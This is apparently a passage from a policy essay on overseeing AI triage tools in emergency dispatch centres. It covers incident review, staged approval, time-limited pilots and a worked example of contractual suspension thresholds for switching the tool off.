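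A board for emergency AI would have to find cases itself, because a wrongly diverted call can easily go unnoticed. It could link each month's diverted calls to death and hospital records, then investigate a sample of the worst outcomes. Investigators would need the call recording, the software's output and the exact version in use. Their findings should go to every service that uses the product, since a fault in one city probably exists in the others.

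The existing incident databases are a poor substitute. The best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, depend mainly on news reports, so they were unlikely to record Seattle's prompts before journalists found them. They also don't count the calls that went well, so they can't be used to calculate how often a system fails. Some entries are wrong, such as one in the OECD monitor that apparently linked Seattle's AI to the Hogan lawsuit. The databases are still useful for finding stories to check.

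### When approval is slow

The main objection to strict approval, and a serious one, is that people may die while a useful tool is under review. At a centre with 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, a tool that raised survival from 10% to 12% would save 20 people a year, so a six-month approval process would mean ten more deaths.

The calculation holds only if the tool works. If it lowered survival to 9%, launching it untested would cause ten more deaths a year until somebody noticed. The two randomised trials so far give little reason to expect a large benefit, though neither rules out a useful one. The best response is therefore to shorten the wait without skipping the tests.

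**Staged approval** lets a service start with the uses that do least harm when the software is wrong. The service could first run a tool in shadow mode, then let it suggest raising a call's priority, and let it suggest lowering one only after it has done well. Seattle started with a riskier use, prompts to divert callers, although the department limited them to calls that seemed minor.

**Time-limited pilots** end on a fixed date unless a public board votes to continue them. The service then has to produce results to keep the tool. Without an end date, the burden of proof falls on critics, who rarely have the records they need to get the tool stopped. The board should also refuse to set a new end date just because the pilot has been renamed.

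A service can approve an AI tool earlier if it has already agreed when to stop using it. It should set these **suspension thresholds** before launch, while nobody yet has to defend the tool's results.

### A worked suspension rule

Take the invented centre from the earlier safety case. It expects 60 of its 10,000 urgent calls a year to end up with too low a priority after a wrong suggestion from the tool, and its limit is 1%. These triggers could go into the contract:

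| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| The count of these errors reaches 25 in one quarter | The medical director switches the tool off that day |
| A patient dies or suffers serious harm after such an error | The tool goes off for that type of call until an outside clinician has reviewed the case, within 24 hours |
| The centre cannot establish the outcome of at least 90% of the calls given a low priority | The tool goes off until the centre has caught up |
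| The provider changes the version without the agreed tests | The centre restores the old version or switches the tool off |
| A group that makes up a tenth of urgent calls has 12 of these errors in a year | An outside auditor investigates within 30 days |

The threshold of 25 errors is 1% of the 2,500 urgent calls in a quarter. If the tool performs as expected, the centre will have about 15 errors a quarter and will reach 25 by chance only about once in 90 quarters. If call-takers catch only half of the tool's mistakes, there will be about 50 errors a quarter, and the count will reach 25 in six or seven weeks. A threshold of 20 would stop the tool about nine days sooner in that case, but it would also stop a tool that performs as expected about once in eight quarters. Hospital records will add some delay at either threshold.

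The follow-up trigger is essential. Without it, a service could avoid ever reaching 25 by not checking what happened to the callers it diverted.

Switching the tool off is safer only if staff do at least as well without it. Suppose call-takers working alone give too low a priority to 3% of urgent calls, and the tool lowers this to 2%, including the errors it causes. Suspending it permanently would then put more callers at risk. During the tool's first year, the centre could test how staff do without it by turning it off on one shift in five, chosen at random. This would provide about 2,000 urgent calls for comparison, which would more often than not be enough to distinguish 3% from 2%.

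Stopping the tool should be easier than restarting it. Any shift supervisor should be able to switch it off without asking permission, and the centre should tell the regional authority within a day. Before turning it back on, the service should explain the cause in writing, show that the correction works on the calls that went wrong and on a fresh sample, and get approval from someone outside the department that bought it.
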